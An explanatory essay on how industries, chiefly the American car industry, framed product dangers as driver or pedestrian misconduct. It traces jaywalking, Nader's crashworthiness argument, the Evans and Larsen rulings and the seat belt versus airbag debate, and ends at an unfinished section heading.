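# Industries that framed product dangers as user misconduct

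## What does it mean to blame the user for a product's danger?

User-misconduct framing presents a product's harms as the result of careless, deviant or criminal use, so that users are expected to change rather than the product. Makers of cars, guns, gambling machines, software and social media have all responded to evidence of harm in this way, and companies that build AI systems could do the same. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, in which the American car industry backed the view that crashes were isolated incidents of human recklessness, to be dealt with by drivers, traffic police and road builders. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader attacked this view, summed up in the slogan "the nut behind the wheel", in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*.

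"Framing" is a term from the study of communication. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent to promote a particular account of the problem, its cause, its moral meaning or its remedy. Framing does not require lying. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described one program as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When they described the same program as leaving 400 to die, 22% did. Similarly, a statement that most fatal crashes involve driver error can be accurate and still steer an audience toward one remedy, because it leaves out whatever else those crashes involved.

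### Cause, blame and liability

Someone who calls a crash the driver's fault may be making any of four claims. The causal claim is that the driver's act brought about the harm. The moral claim is that the driver deserves the blame. The legal claim is that the manufacturer owes the victim nothing, and the remedial claim is that drivers should change rather than the car. In conversation, people tend to treat these as one claim, but a person can accept the causal claim and reject any of the others.

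A person can cause an injury without deserving blame for it. Susan Baker and William Haddon, who studied injuries the way epidemiologists study disease, describe a driver who fails to see a car coming from his right at an intersection (*Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, 1974). His failure is a cause of the crash, and other people will probably blame him for it. But structures near the corner may have blocked his view, or his car may have given him a narrow field of vision. Whether he deserves blame depends on whether he could reasonably have done better, which we can't tell just from knowing that his failure was a cause.

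Baker and Haddon also compare pedestrian deaths in two cities. In Baltimore, most of the dead were very young, elderly or drunk, which makes it easy to blame the deaths on how pedestrians behave. In Rio de Janeiro, most were working-age adults who had not been drinking, and that group died at about 20 times the Baltimore rate. Sober adults in Rio are unlikely to have been 20 times as careless. Baker and Haddon attribute part of the difference to streets that were unusually dangerous to walk on.

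The legal claim does not follow either, because courts examine the product as well as the user. A design defect is a flaw in how a maker planned a product. If every ladder of one model tips over when an adult climbs it, the model has a design defect, whereas a single ladder with a cracked rung has a manufacturing defect. CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a law school text, quotes a widely cited test from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a 1998 statement of American law by the American Law Institute. Under that test, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative could have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it leaves the product not reasonably safe.

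Foreseeable misuse is wrong use, such as standing on a chair, that a maker could reasonably have expected and may therefore have to design for. FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts* describes an older test based on whether the product performed as an ordinary consumer would expect in intended and reasonably foreseeable use. New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-1*, a model jury instruction, gives the example of a food slicer whose blade kept running after a user took off the guard to wipe it clean. The instruction includes the slicer because it lacked an interlock, a device that would have stopped the blade when the guard came off.

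This does not make manufacturers responsible for everything. In another model charge, the New Jersey Courts quote a formulation of the basic question, which is whether the maker was, on balance, right or wrong not to adopt a particular feature. They add that a design is not defective just because a better alternative exists.

### Changing the user or changing the product

People who accept the remedial claim will spend money on users and leave the product alone. A behavioral remedy tries to change what users do, through education, warnings, policing or penalties. A design remedy changes the product so that it causes less harm even if users behave as before. For example, a city can purify the public water supply, or it can tell every household to boil its own water. Haddon, in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), called measures "passive" if they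 need no action from individuals and "active" if they need a lot, and he treated the difference as a scale. A seat belt falls somewhere in the middle, because the maker installs it but the occupant still has to buckle it.

In ordinary talk, people easily slide from naming a cause to choosing a remedy. *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation* (Popa, 2016) quotes the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood on a practical sense of the word, in which the cause of an event is something we can produce or prevent, and by doing so produce or prevent the event. In this sense, whoever names "the cause" of a crash has already picked out the thing to change. A collision at the blind intersection has several such causes, since the driver could look harder, the city could clear the corner, and the carmaker could widen the view from the driver's seat.

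A toy example, with invented numbers, shows how badly the share of user error can mislead. Suppose that 100 people die on the roads and that 85 of the deaths involve a driver's error. One proposal is a campaign that removes one error in ten. The other is a change to the car that makes 30% of all the fatal crashes survivable. For either proposal,

deaths prevented = deaths the measure could reach × the fraction of them it prevents.

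The campaign prevents 85 × 0.10 = 8.5 deaths. The car change prevents 100 × 0.30 = 30.

The car change therefore prevents more than three times as many deaths as the campaign, even though drivers made errors in 85% of the deaths. The campaign could prevent at most 85 deaths, and only if it eliminated driver error entirely. To match the car change, it would have to eliminate about 35% of errors (30 ÷ 85). If it eliminated half of them, it would prevent 42.5 deaths, more than the car change does. If the car change works equally well whatever started the crash, adopting both measures would prevent about 36 deaths rather than 38.5, because the new car would have saved some of the people the campaign saves.

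The arithmetic assumes that people drive the same way in the safer car, but they may not. The traffic-safety site Science Serving Society uses the term "human behavior feedback" for users' reactions to a safety change, which can reduce or cancel the expected benefit. In the toy example, reactions such as driving faster would have to cancel about 72% of the benefit before the campaign did as well as the safer car.

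Assuming that a campaign prevents only one error in ten may not be too pessimistic. Baker and Haddon report a trial in a community with two television cables. Viewers on one cable repeatedly saw professionally made messages urging them to wear seat belts, but their belt use did not rise. This was one campaign about one habit, but few safety programs of the time had been properly tested.

The share of cases with user error is a poor guide because an injury usually has several causes, each of them necessary on that occasion. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman set out the general model in 1976. *Educational note*, a primer on types of causes, explains that a set of "component causes" are together sufficient to cause a disease, and that the same component can belong to more than one set. For example, a drunk driver might die in a crash on a bend with no guardrail, in a car whose steering column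 does not give way. If any one of these three factors had been absent, the driver might have lived. An investigator could truthfully count this death under driver error, under road design and under car design.

Shares of this kind can therefore add up to more than 100%, as *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* points out for occupational exposures. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, researchers commonly use such fractions to summarize how much of a disease they can explain, without an intervention in mind.

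Baker and Haddon concluded that planners should choose measures by how much injury they prevent, regardless of which contributing factors matter most. They thought alcohol was probably the most important human factor in the lead-up to serious crashes, but they still recommended airbags and good guardrails, which protect people whether the driver is drunk or inexperienced or a tire blows out. Haddon argued that if officials had insisted on changing behavior to prevent polio, they would still be trying to keep children out of swimming pools instead of vaccinating them.

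The best-known estimate of the share of accidents caused by human error comes from factories. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, H. W. Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company, attributed 88% of industrial accidents to unsafe acts, 10% to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions and 2% to causes that nobody could prevent. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) reports that he used 12,000 closed insurance claims and 63,000 records from plant owners. Attempts to find the original data have failed, and Manuele knew from his own consulting work that insurance claim reports rarely had a place to enter causes. A bigger problem is that Heinrich attributed each accident to a person or to a machine, never to both. Pennsylvania's figures for 1953, which allowed both, linked 93% of nonfatal injuries to unsafe acts and 92% to hazardous conditions. In *Relation of Accident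 Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich describes a worker who removes the guard from a lathe's gears against instructions and gets hurt, and he insists that the record give the cause as "disregard of instruction". The New Jersey instruction on the slicer concerns much the same event but focuses on the machine. Manuele prefers a rule from the quality expert W. Edwards Deming, that 85% of problems lie in the system and 15% with the worker, but this rule has the same flaw as Heinrich's because it divides up causes that occur together.

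### What blaming users can displace

Critics of the framing argue that blaming users in practice hinders redesign of the product, though a society can in principle do both. Haddon accused carmakers of blaming victims for years to avoid providing better crash protection. As president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, he was a party to that fight, but the companies did argue openly that such protection was the private individual's responsibility. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a critic of Heinrich recalls an insurance broker who told managers, as part of a sales pitch, that unsafe acts cause 85% to 95% of accidents. The critic worried that such numbers let upper management avoid responsibility.

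Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) extend the argument to AI in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*. They write that attention in policy debates is limited, so moral talk about individuals tends to crowd out talk about laws and product design. Their evidence comes from studies of the climate debate, and it is so far a reasonable guess that the same happens with AI.

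Blaming the user is sometimes fair, because some harms do depend mainly on conduct. A kitchen knife sharp enough to cut meat can also cut a person, so its maker can do little to redesign it, and it makes sense to focus on the person who stabs someone. Haddon accepted measures aimed at individuals, provided they met the same standard as any other measure, which was how much harm they reduced. Maitra and colleagues think it right that lawyers have faced penalties for citing false AI-generated information in court, because lawyers have their own professional duty.

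In guidance quoted by Manuele, the US Department of Energy advises investigators not to assign an "unsafe act" to a worker until they have shown that the hazard analysis, supervision and review of procedures were adequate. It makes sense to investigate consumer products in the same order, examining the design before blaming the user, though the user's conduct may still turn out to be the main problem.

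### Five questions for comparing industries

How well the framing fits varies between industries, and even between harms within an industry. Five questions bring out most of the differences.

1. Who suffers the harm, the user or a bystander? A gambler who loses his savings at least chose to play. A pedestrian had no say in the car or in how its driver behaved, so a warning to users offers her protection only if other people heed it.
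2. Could the maker have foreseen the misuse? Someone was always going to clean the slicer with the guard off. A maker has a better excuse when the misuse is rare and strange.
3. Could the maker cheaply change the design? An interlock leaves a slicer as useful as it was before, whereas a blunt kitchen knife is no use to anyone.
4. Who holds the data on harm? Heinrich drew on the files of insurers and plant owners, and outsiders could not check his count. By 1974, Baker and Haddon report, a US agency was collecting product injuries every night from 119 hospital emergency rooms, and officials used the results to set safety standards. Where a company alone holds the records, its account of what users did wrong is hard to dispute.
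5. Have measures aimed at users worked? The television messages about seat belts changed nothing, while campaigns against drunk driving did reduce deaths.

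## How did the blame for car deaths move from the driver to the car?

In the 1910s and early 1920s, most people outside the American car industry blamed drivers for car deaths, and carmakers first had to shift some of that blame onto the people drivers hit. Custom and law gave city residents as much right to the roadway as anyone in a vehicle, and they walked in it wherever they liked and let their children play there. *Street Rivals* (Norton 2007) estimates that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929. About three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians.

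Courts mostly sided with pedestrians. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* quotes a New York judge who said in 1923 that nobody had an inherent right to drive, only a privilege that the state could restrict or withdraw. A safety expert said the same year that the average juror made the car's owner pay regardless of who was responsible. A judge struck down a rule in Joliet, Illinois, that required pedestrians to cross at right angles or on crosswalks.

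People who blamed drivers could still call for changes to the car. Drivers ignored speed limits of 8 or 10 miles per hour, so many residents wanted governors, devices that cap a car's speed. When the magazine *American City* polled police chiefs in the mid-1920s, 318 favored governors and 161 opposed them. In Cincinnati, cars were killing about 100 people a year. A citizens' committee there put an ordinance on the November 1923 ballot that would have required every car in the city to have a governor set to 25 miles per hour.

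Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* recounts the campaign over the ordinance. One manufacturer, Walter Pentlarge, paid the supporters' entire budget of $1,392.66. Eight years earlier he had hit a four-year-old boy with his car, and the boy was ruled at fault. Opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors and bought full-page advertisements warning that the ordinance would wall off the city from visitors. The ordinance lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012. Scientific American's *Why America's Love Affair with Cars Is No Accident* credits carmakers with gathering the support to defeat it, but the opposition also included the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council. Opponents also made the reasonable engineering objection that a driver could shift into neutral and coast downhill as fast as the wheels would turn.

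The threat of such laws worried the car clubs and other automotive interests, who called themselves "motordom". Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned his allies that bad publicity over casualties could bring nearly unbearable restrictions, and he wanted to persuade city people that streets were made for vehicles. Motordom used the word "jaywalker" as part of this effort. Norton found examples of the word from as early as 1909 and describes motorists taking up an obscure Midwestern insult, although Scientific American reports that the industry invented it. The American Automobile Association also became schools' leading supplier of safety lessons, which taught children to stay out of the street. By 1930 most people accepted, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for cars.

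### Engineering, education and enforcement

From the 1920s to the 1960s, safety work in the United States followed the "three E's" of engineering, education and enforcement. UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States* lists the offenders of that period as reckless drivers, jaywalkers and badly designed roads, but not the car itself. Engineering meant wider curves and divided highways, education meant driver training and slogans, and enforcement meant traffic police. Carmakers could support all three without changing their models. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history published by the Federal Highway Administration, describes the industry supporting them for decades while its cars grew bigger, faster and more powerful.

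Much of the message that drivers were to blame reached the public through organizations that looked independent. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who opened hearings on traffic safety in March 1965, spoke of a "traffic safety establishment" of police forces, state commissions and groups such as the National Safety Council. Carmakers gave money to these organizations and sometimes sat on their boards. Ralph Nader thought the car and insurance industries financed them as a cheap alternative to building safer vehicles. He complained that the council was saturating the country with slogans and broadcasts about careful driving. Safety advocates of the time often called the driver "the nut behind the wheel".

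Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*, an essay from April 1966, reports that car companies had for years blamed the driver by citing the council's estimate that careless driving caused 85% of all accidents. But Time quoted the council's president, Howard Pyle, as saying that there was no single offender and that the causes were all interlocked.

Even if the 85% figure was accurate, it would not have shown which remedy saves the most lives, because it concerned only how accidents begin. Whether a driver survives an accident also depends on what his chest hits.

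### The second collision

Doctors called attention to the car's design before Nader did. In the mid-1950s, drawing on early crash-injury research, they divided each crash into two collisions. First the car hits a ditch or another vehicle, and a fraction of a second later the people inside hit the dashboard, windshield or steering column, or fly out onto the road. Surgeons usually didn't know who had caused the first collision, but they could see the injuries from the second. Doctors asked for padded dashboards, collapsible steering columns, safety glass and door latches that stayed shut.

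Nader used the medical observation to argue for regulating carmakers. He made the argument in a 1959 magazine article, in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965, and in testimony to Ribicoff's subcommittee on February 10, 1966.

1. The second collision does most of the injuring, and its severity depends on the inside of the car as well as on the crash.
2. Most people who crash are ordinary. Nader cited research at the federal Bureau of Public Roads, which had found that the great bulk of accidents involve normally responsible drivers working near the limits of their ability. Removing a reckless minority from the road would therefore leave most crashes in place.
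3. Drivers will go on making mistakes, because nobody can drive perfectly at all times and in all conditions.
4. There should therefore be a "second line of defense" for people who have already made the mistake, including those who were looking out of the window or drunk.
5. This defense should come first, because a few manufacturers control it and because it lasts. A padded dashboard works every day for the life of the car, whereas a driver has to pay attention again on every trip.

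In testimony that Weingroff quotes, Nader told the senators that a decent society would try to keep even a bad driver from dying because of one brief lapse. This argument didn't depend on whether the driver was morally to blame, so Nader could accept everything the industry believed about drivers and still ask for a different steering column.

Nader also claimed that a crashworthy car would protect the innocent people whom a bad driver hits. That is true of people in other crashworthy cars, but a padded dashboard does not protect pedestrians. They had dominated the debate in the 1920s but were marginal to the one over crashworthiness. *The Automobile Manufacturer's Liability to Pedestrians for Exterior Design*, a law review note, counts 10,600 pedestrians among the 54,700 people who died in US traffic in 1971.

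Carmakers replied that buyers would not pay. Ford had advertised a model on its safety features in 1956, and when the car sold badly, the industry concluded that safety did not sell. Frederic Donner, the chairman of General Motors (GM), told the subcommittee that his company worked in "a climate of public acceptance", so new safety features were first sold as options and became standard once customers wanted them. Turn signals had become standard this way. This is a better argument than blaming drivers, but in making it GM conceded that it knew how to make its cars safer. The argument also suggests a reason for regulation, since a rule that binds every carmaker keeps each from losing sales to a cheaper and more dangerous rival.

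Time found Nader's book arresting but one-sided, and accused writers like him of putting all the blame on machines. Kroll and colleagues instead thought he saw responsibility for auto safety as spread across society. The book supports both readings to some extent, because Nader attacked nearly every part of the national safety effort but criticized Detroit's carmakers most harshly.

### The investigation of Nader and the 1966 act

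GM's executives did badly at the hearings in the summer of 1965. Senator Robert Kennedy got them to say that the company had spent about $1.25 million on safety research in a year when it earned $1.7 billion. They tried to explain that the $1.25 million covered only outside research. GM later said it spent a total of $193 million a year on safety, including testing, engineering and driver training, but by then people remembered the first comparison.

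Shortly before Nader's book came out, GM hired a lawyer, who hired private detectives to investigate Nader. They questioned his friends and relatives about his politics, his love life and whether his Lebanese parentage had made him anti-Semitic. After his February testimony, a guard noticed two men following him into a Senate office building. Jerome Sonosky, the subcommittee's staff director, told Ribicoff about the incident and said he thought a strong auto safety bill would now pass. GM acknowledged a "routine investigation" on March 9, and on March 22 its president, James Roche, apologized to Nader at a nationally televised hearing. Nader sued, and in 1970 the company settled for $425,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

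Congress then quickly passed a bill on vehicles and a companion bill that set up a national framework for state safety programs. Weingroff gives the dates and votes for both.

| Date in 1966 | Vehicle safety bill | Highway safety bill |
|---|---|---|
| June 24, Senate | 76 to 0 | Voice vote, no dissent |
| August 17 and 18, House | 317 to 0 | 317 to 3 |
| August 31 and September 1, final Senate passage | Voice vote | No recorded vote |
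| Final House passage | 365 to 0 | 360 to 3 |
| September 9 | President Johnson signs | President Johnson signs |

The scandal probably made the law tougher but did not create it. Johnson had sent his proposals to Congress on March 2, a week before GM admitted anything, and the committees then strengthened them. Dan Cordtz, a reporter for *Fortune*, found that many supporters of the legislation thought GM's conduct was the main reason Congress was willing to pass a tough bill. The vehicle act gave a federal agency the power to set safety standards for new cars, and Johnson chose William Haddon to run both programs.

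### Must a car be safe to crash in?

Courts were dealing with the same dispute over the second collision, and at first GM won. Roy Evans was crossing an intersection in a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon when another car hit it from the left. The side collapsed and killed him. His widow argued that the car's X-shaped frame, which had no side rails, made it unreasonably dangerous in a collision that GM could foresee. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled that a car's intended purpose does not include colliding with things, even if the maker can foresee that it will. The judges reasoned that GM also knew people sometimes drive into water, yet nobody thought it had to fit its cars with pontoons.

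Judge Kiley dissented. He thought a maker owed buyers reasonable protection in foreseeable accidents that they could not avoid by driving carefully. He noted that GM's advertising for the 1959 Oldsmobile had praised steel side rails for "added protection against impacts on the body sides". The pontoon comparison is weak because collisions happen daily, while cars rarely end up in rivers, and because a side rail is an ordinary part that GM was already selling on another model.

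Two years later a different appeals court sided with Kiley. Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on crash drove the steering shaft back into his head. The shaft was one solid piece that ran from ahead of the front tires to directly in front of the driver. Larsen claimed that it had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. GM answered that it had no duty to build a car "incapable of injurious misuse".

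The Eighth Circuit rejected this defense in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). The judges reasoned that cars are intended for travel on roads, which brings collisions. They cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time involved in an accident that injures or kills someone. Because a maker knows this when it designs a car, it must take reasonable care to limit the injuries, whether or not the driver was at fault. Lawyers call this rule the crashworthiness doctrine. The court limited it in two ways.

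- A maker does not have to build an accident-proof car. It owes reasonable care, judged by what engineers can do at the time.
- It pays only for the added injury. If a crash would have broken a driver's arm in any car, and a badly placed steering shaft also fractures his skull, the maker may owe him for the skull but not for the arm.

GM objected that nobody could reliably separate the two injuries, but the court thought juries could, just as they already divided damages between people who were both at fault. GM also argued that safety standards should come from the new federal act, but the act provides that a maker who meets the federal standards can still be sued. The trial judge had dismissed the case before trial, so the appeals court assumed for the sake of argument that the Corvair's steering was defective and sent the case back without deciding whether it was.

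Neither court could overrule the other, and each was interpreting a different state's law, Indiana's in *Evans* and Michigan's in *Larsen*. Other courts gradually settled the matter by following *Larsen*. The Seventh Circuit's *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977) concerned a driver who died of burns after his truck jackknifed, hit an overpass support and caught fire when its fuel tank ruptured. The judges observed that *Evans* now put them in a distinct minority, and they abandoned it.

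Crashworthiness did not make carmakers answerable for everything a bad driver does. In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation*, decided a year after *Evans*, the Seventh Circuit ruled against a man hurt by a speeding driver. He had not claimed that the car's brakes or steering had failed, or that anything had stopped its driver from going slower. *Huff* overruled that decision only insofar as it rested on *Evans*. *Larsen* imposed a duty to make cars safer in a crash, but not the separate duty to stop them from going too fast, which Cincinnati's voters had turned down in 1923.

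### How many lives did safer cars save?

Vehicle safety technologies saved an estimated 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 through 2012, according to a 2015 report by Charles Kahane of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that grew out of the 1966 act.

Nobody can count people who did not die, so Kahane worked backward from those who did. For each technology he took an estimate of how much it reduces the risk of death, drawn from the agency's statistical studies of real crashes. He applied that estimate to the deaths in vehicles that had the technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device prevents 20% of deaths and that 80 people died in cars fitted with it. Without the device, 80 ÷ 0.80 = 100 people would have died, so it saved 20. In general, if *e* is the fraction of deaths that a device prevents,

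lives saved = deaths despite the device × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*).

The total depends heavily on *e*. If the device prevents only 10% of deaths, the same 80 deaths imply about 9 lives saved instead of 20. The estimate also counts lives saved by the technology regardless of who deserves the credit. It includes equipment that carmakers installed before any federal standard required it, and more than half of the total comes from seat belts, which help only people who wear them.

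### The case against Nader

The journalist Kenneth Whyte thinks Nader and his allies may have made the roads more dangerous than they needed to be. In Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader's 'Sack of Detroit'*, he makes three main charges.

Nader had written that the 1960 to 1963 Corvairs tended to break away at the rear, go out of control and roll over. NHTSA tested the car and concluded in 1972 that its handling did not make it abnormally likely to lose control or roll over, and that it performed at least as well as some contemporary cars. By then GM had stopped making the Corvair. Plaintiffs had filed more than 100 lawsuits over the car, and Whyte reports that they lost, dropped the suits or settled for small sums.

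The 1972 finding that the Corvair handled as well as its rivals counts against Nader, who had made the car his leading example. It does not affect his argument about the second collision, because it concerned how the car behaved before a crash, and a car that steers well can still have a steering shaft that injures its driver. Matching other cars of the time also shows little about the Corvair's safety if, as Nader claimed, most of them were unsafe.

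Whyte's second charge is that the old approach was working. Between the early 1920s and the late 1950s, he writes, deaths per mile driven fell by 80%, when nearly all the effort went into roads, laws and drivers. The number of deaths stayed high because Americans were driving much more. His figures are a good reason not to dismiss the three E's as a public relations exercise. Norton's *Four Paradigms (2015)* likewise warns historians against judging traffic safety in one era by the standards of another. But pedestrians also left the streets during those decades and medicine improved, so the falling death rate does not show that slogans worked. It also does not show that safer interiors would have failed to reduce deaths further.

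Third, Whyte disputes a claim by Nader and NHTSA that the 1966 legislation saved 3.5 million lives in 50 years, because that number also includes the effects of seat belt and drunk driving laws. He adds that several of the most effective changes came from the General Services Administration, which buys the government's cars and had started demanding safer interiors before the act passed. He credits energy-absorbing steering columns with saving 79,989 lives from 1960 to 2012, better door locks with 42,135, improved instrument panels with 34,477 and modified windshields with 9,853.

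Those four items add up to about 166,000 lives, and all four are changes to the car that work without any action by the driver. Whyte's figures therefore support the case for safer design but weaken the case for the 1966 act. Their bearing on the act is uncertain, though, because collapsible columns became standard on most 1967 models, after the hearings, when legislation already looked inevitable. It is hard to know how much the government's purchasing rules would have achieved without the threat of further action by Congress.

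Whyte is more persuasive when he describes what Nader's side neglected. Nader assumed that drivers would not change. He opposed laws requiring people to wear seat belts, and told a government hearing in 1983 that Prohibition had shown such laws would not work. He was also skeptical that the law could do much about drunk driving. Other countries acted sooner on both. According to Whyte, traffic deaths fell by 81% in the Netherlands over three decades from 1972, compared with 41% in the United States. The countries differed in many other ways, so the gap can't all be due to seat belts and alcohol.

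### The 94% figure

In 2015 NHTSA published a short summary of a survey of 5,470 crashes that investigators had examined between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, they recorded a "critical reason", the last event in the chain that led to it. They assigned that reason to the driver in 94% of cases, and to vehicles and the environment in about 2% each. Companies and officials then repeated the result as a finding that human error causes 94% of crashes. Developers of self-driving cars also liked it because it seemed to show how many crashes they could prevent by replacing the driver.

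The summary states that the critical reason was not meant as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. For example, suppose a driver brakes too late on a badly lit road with a confusing junction. The investigator assigns the crash to the driver because the late braking came last, and the percentage doesn't account for the lighting. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, told the Associated Press in January 2022 that the Department of Transportation should stop using the number. She said it was inaccurate and relieved everyone but drivers, including the department, of responsibility for safety.

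## Did seat belt laws or airbags save more lives?

Seat belts have saved several times as many American lives as airbags, even though carmakers promoted belt laws partly to avoid having to install airbags. The laws' share of the lives saved by belts is harder to determine, because some people buckled up without them.

Unlike a manual seat belt, an airbag works without any action by the occupant. It stays folded inside the steering column or dashboard until a sensor detects a sudden enough deceleration, then inflates in front of the occupant and quickly deflates. White's 1983 Supreme Court opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* calls such devices "passive restraints", a term that also covered automatic belts, which stayed attached to the door and closed around people when they shut it.

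### The dispute over automatic protection

In 1967 the federal government issued its first rule requiring belts in all new cars. So few people wore them that in 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring passive restraints. A 1972 version of the rule gave carmakers until August 1975 to protect everyone in the front seats automatically. For the two years before that, they could instead install belts with an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the belts were buckled.

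Most carmakers chose the interlock, and the public hated it. In 1974 Congress barred federal standards from requiring the device or accepting it as a way to comply. It did the same for continuous warning buzzers, and gave itself the power to veto later rules on passive restraints. The interlock in cars bothered everyone who didn't want to wear a belt, which at the time was most drivers, while one on the New Jersey food slicer would have bothered users only when the guard was off.

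Successive transportation secretaries then reversed one another. William Coleman suspended the passive restraint requirement in 1976. He thought the technology was ready but expected the public to resist it, so he proposed trying it in up to 500,000 cars first. Brock Adams, who took over months later, reinstated the requirement in 1977, to cover large cars from model year 1982 and all cars by 1984. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981 a third secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the question, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, a critical collection of industry statements, quotes a letter in which GM had urged the White House budget office to eliminate the requirement so that car sales could recover. NHTSA withdrew the rule later that year.

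NHTSA still thought that airbags worked. In 1977 it had expected carmakers to install airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and most of those belts could be detached and left that way. NHTSA had itself approved detachable belts at a manufacturer's request. Anyone who detached one would have to buckle up to be protected, and NHTSA expected that people wouldn't. It dropped the requirement, reasoning that the rule might achieve little for its cost of about $1 billion.

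Insurers, including State Farm, challenged the withdrawal. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that it was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency has not adequately justified. All nine justices agreed that if people were going to detach automatic belts, the logical response was to require airbags, and that NHTSA had not written a single sentence about that option.

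The justices split 5 to 4 on whether NHTSA had also dismissed detachable belts too quickly. White argued for the majority that people's inertia would favor belt use, because an automatic belt, once reattached, would keep protecting its user until someone detached it again. Surveys of cars with automatic belts had found more than twice the usual rate of belt use. Justice William Rehnquist replied for the minority that the drivers in those surveys had chosen to buy the belts and that their cars also had interlocks. The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA to reconsider the rule and give better reasons for whatever it decided, but did not order anyone to install airbags.

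### Carmakers campaign for belt laws

In July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a rule that, according to a Justice Department brief, required carmakers to phase in passive restraints over four years from September 1986, until every new car had them. But the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the US population passed belt laws that met federal criteria by April 1989.

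Carmakers now had a financial reason to change what drivers did. They funded Traffic Safety Now, which lobbied and campaigned for state belt laws, the kind of law Nader opposed. New York's law was the first, in December 1984. By the end of 1987, at least 29 states and the District of Columbia had one. But many of these laws were too weak to meet the federal criteria, and the requirement survived.

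Carmakers at first complied mostly by installing automatic belts, but airbags proved popular with buyers. Lee Iacocca had told President Nixon, in a secretly taped meeting, that shoulder harnesses and head rests were "complete wastes of money". By 1990 Chrysler, which he then ran, was installing driver airbags as standard in the cars it built in the United States. In 1991 Congress required frontal airbags in all new cars from model year 1998 and in light trucks from the following year, so the industry had to install them even though it had paid to promote belt laws.

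### How much protection does each provide?

Lap and shoulder belts reduce the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by 45%, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). For someone who isn't wearing a belt, a frontal airbag reduces the risk by only about 14%, averaged over all kinds of crashes. A belt and an airbag together reduce it by about half. The airbag adds so little because it is designed for frontal impacts and does much less in side impacts and rollovers.

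Airbags do better in the crashes they are meant for. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* reports that in head-on crashes with other vehicles, belts cut drivers' risk of death by 42%, and airbags cut the remaining risk for belted drivers by another 25%. Of 879 drivers who would have died with neither, 510 would still have died with belts alone and 381 with both, a 57% reduction.

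The number of lives a belt saves also depends on how many people wear it:

lives saved = people who would otherwise die × share wearing belts × reduction in risk.

Seat belt use averaged 31% across the states just before their laws took effect, according to Cohen and Einav's 2003 economics paper, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. Suppose 10,000 people in front seats have crashes that would kill all of them without a seat belt or airbag.

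- If 31% of them wear belts, belts save 10,000 × 0.31 × 0.45 = 1,395.
- If all of them have airbags and nobody wears a belt, airbags save 10,000 × 0.14 = 1,400.
- If 91% of them wear belts, belts save 10,000 × 0.91 × 0.45 = 4,095.

Before seat belt laws, so few people wore belts that putting an airbag in every car would have saved about as many lives as belts were saving. It was therefore reasonable for NHTSA to want airbags in the 1970s. Belts went on to save far more lives than airbags only because more people started wearing them. In 2025, roadside observers found 91.3% of adults in front seats wearing belts.

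The last figure in the example is too high, because people who have serious crashes wear belts less often than other people. In 2024 observers found that 91.2% of front-seat occupants wore belts in daylight, yet about 40% of those who died in daytime crashes were unbelted. If belted and unbelted people had been equally likely to have such crashes, the unbelted share of deaths would have been about 15%. If belts cut the risk of death by 45%, as assumed earlier, a 40% unbelted share means that only about 73% of people in potentially fatal crashes were wearing belts. At that rate belts would save about 3,300 of the 10,000, still more than twice as many as airbags alone.

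Federal estimates of actual lives saved also favor belts. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019), the source of the most recent annual figures here, adds that belts could have saved another 2,549 people that year if everyone had worn them.

| Period | Lives saved by seat belts | Lives saved by frontal airbags |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 2012 (Kahane) | 329,715 | 42,856 |
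| 2012 (Kahane) | 15,485 | 2,930 |
| 2017 (NHTSA) | 14,955 | 2,790 |

Comparing totals since 1960 is unfair to airbags, which did not become common until the 1990s. But in 2012, when more than nine in ten cars and light trucks on the road had at least a driver airbag, belts still saved about five times as many people as airbags did. In Kahane's model, the number of lives credited to each device depends on the order in which the model removes the devices from the car. NHTSA's official figures for 2012 avoid this problem by estimating each device's effect directly, with the rest of the car unchanged. These figures are lower than Kahane's, at 12,174 lives saved by belts and 2,213 by airbags, but the ratio is similar.

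### How much of the credit belongs to the laws?

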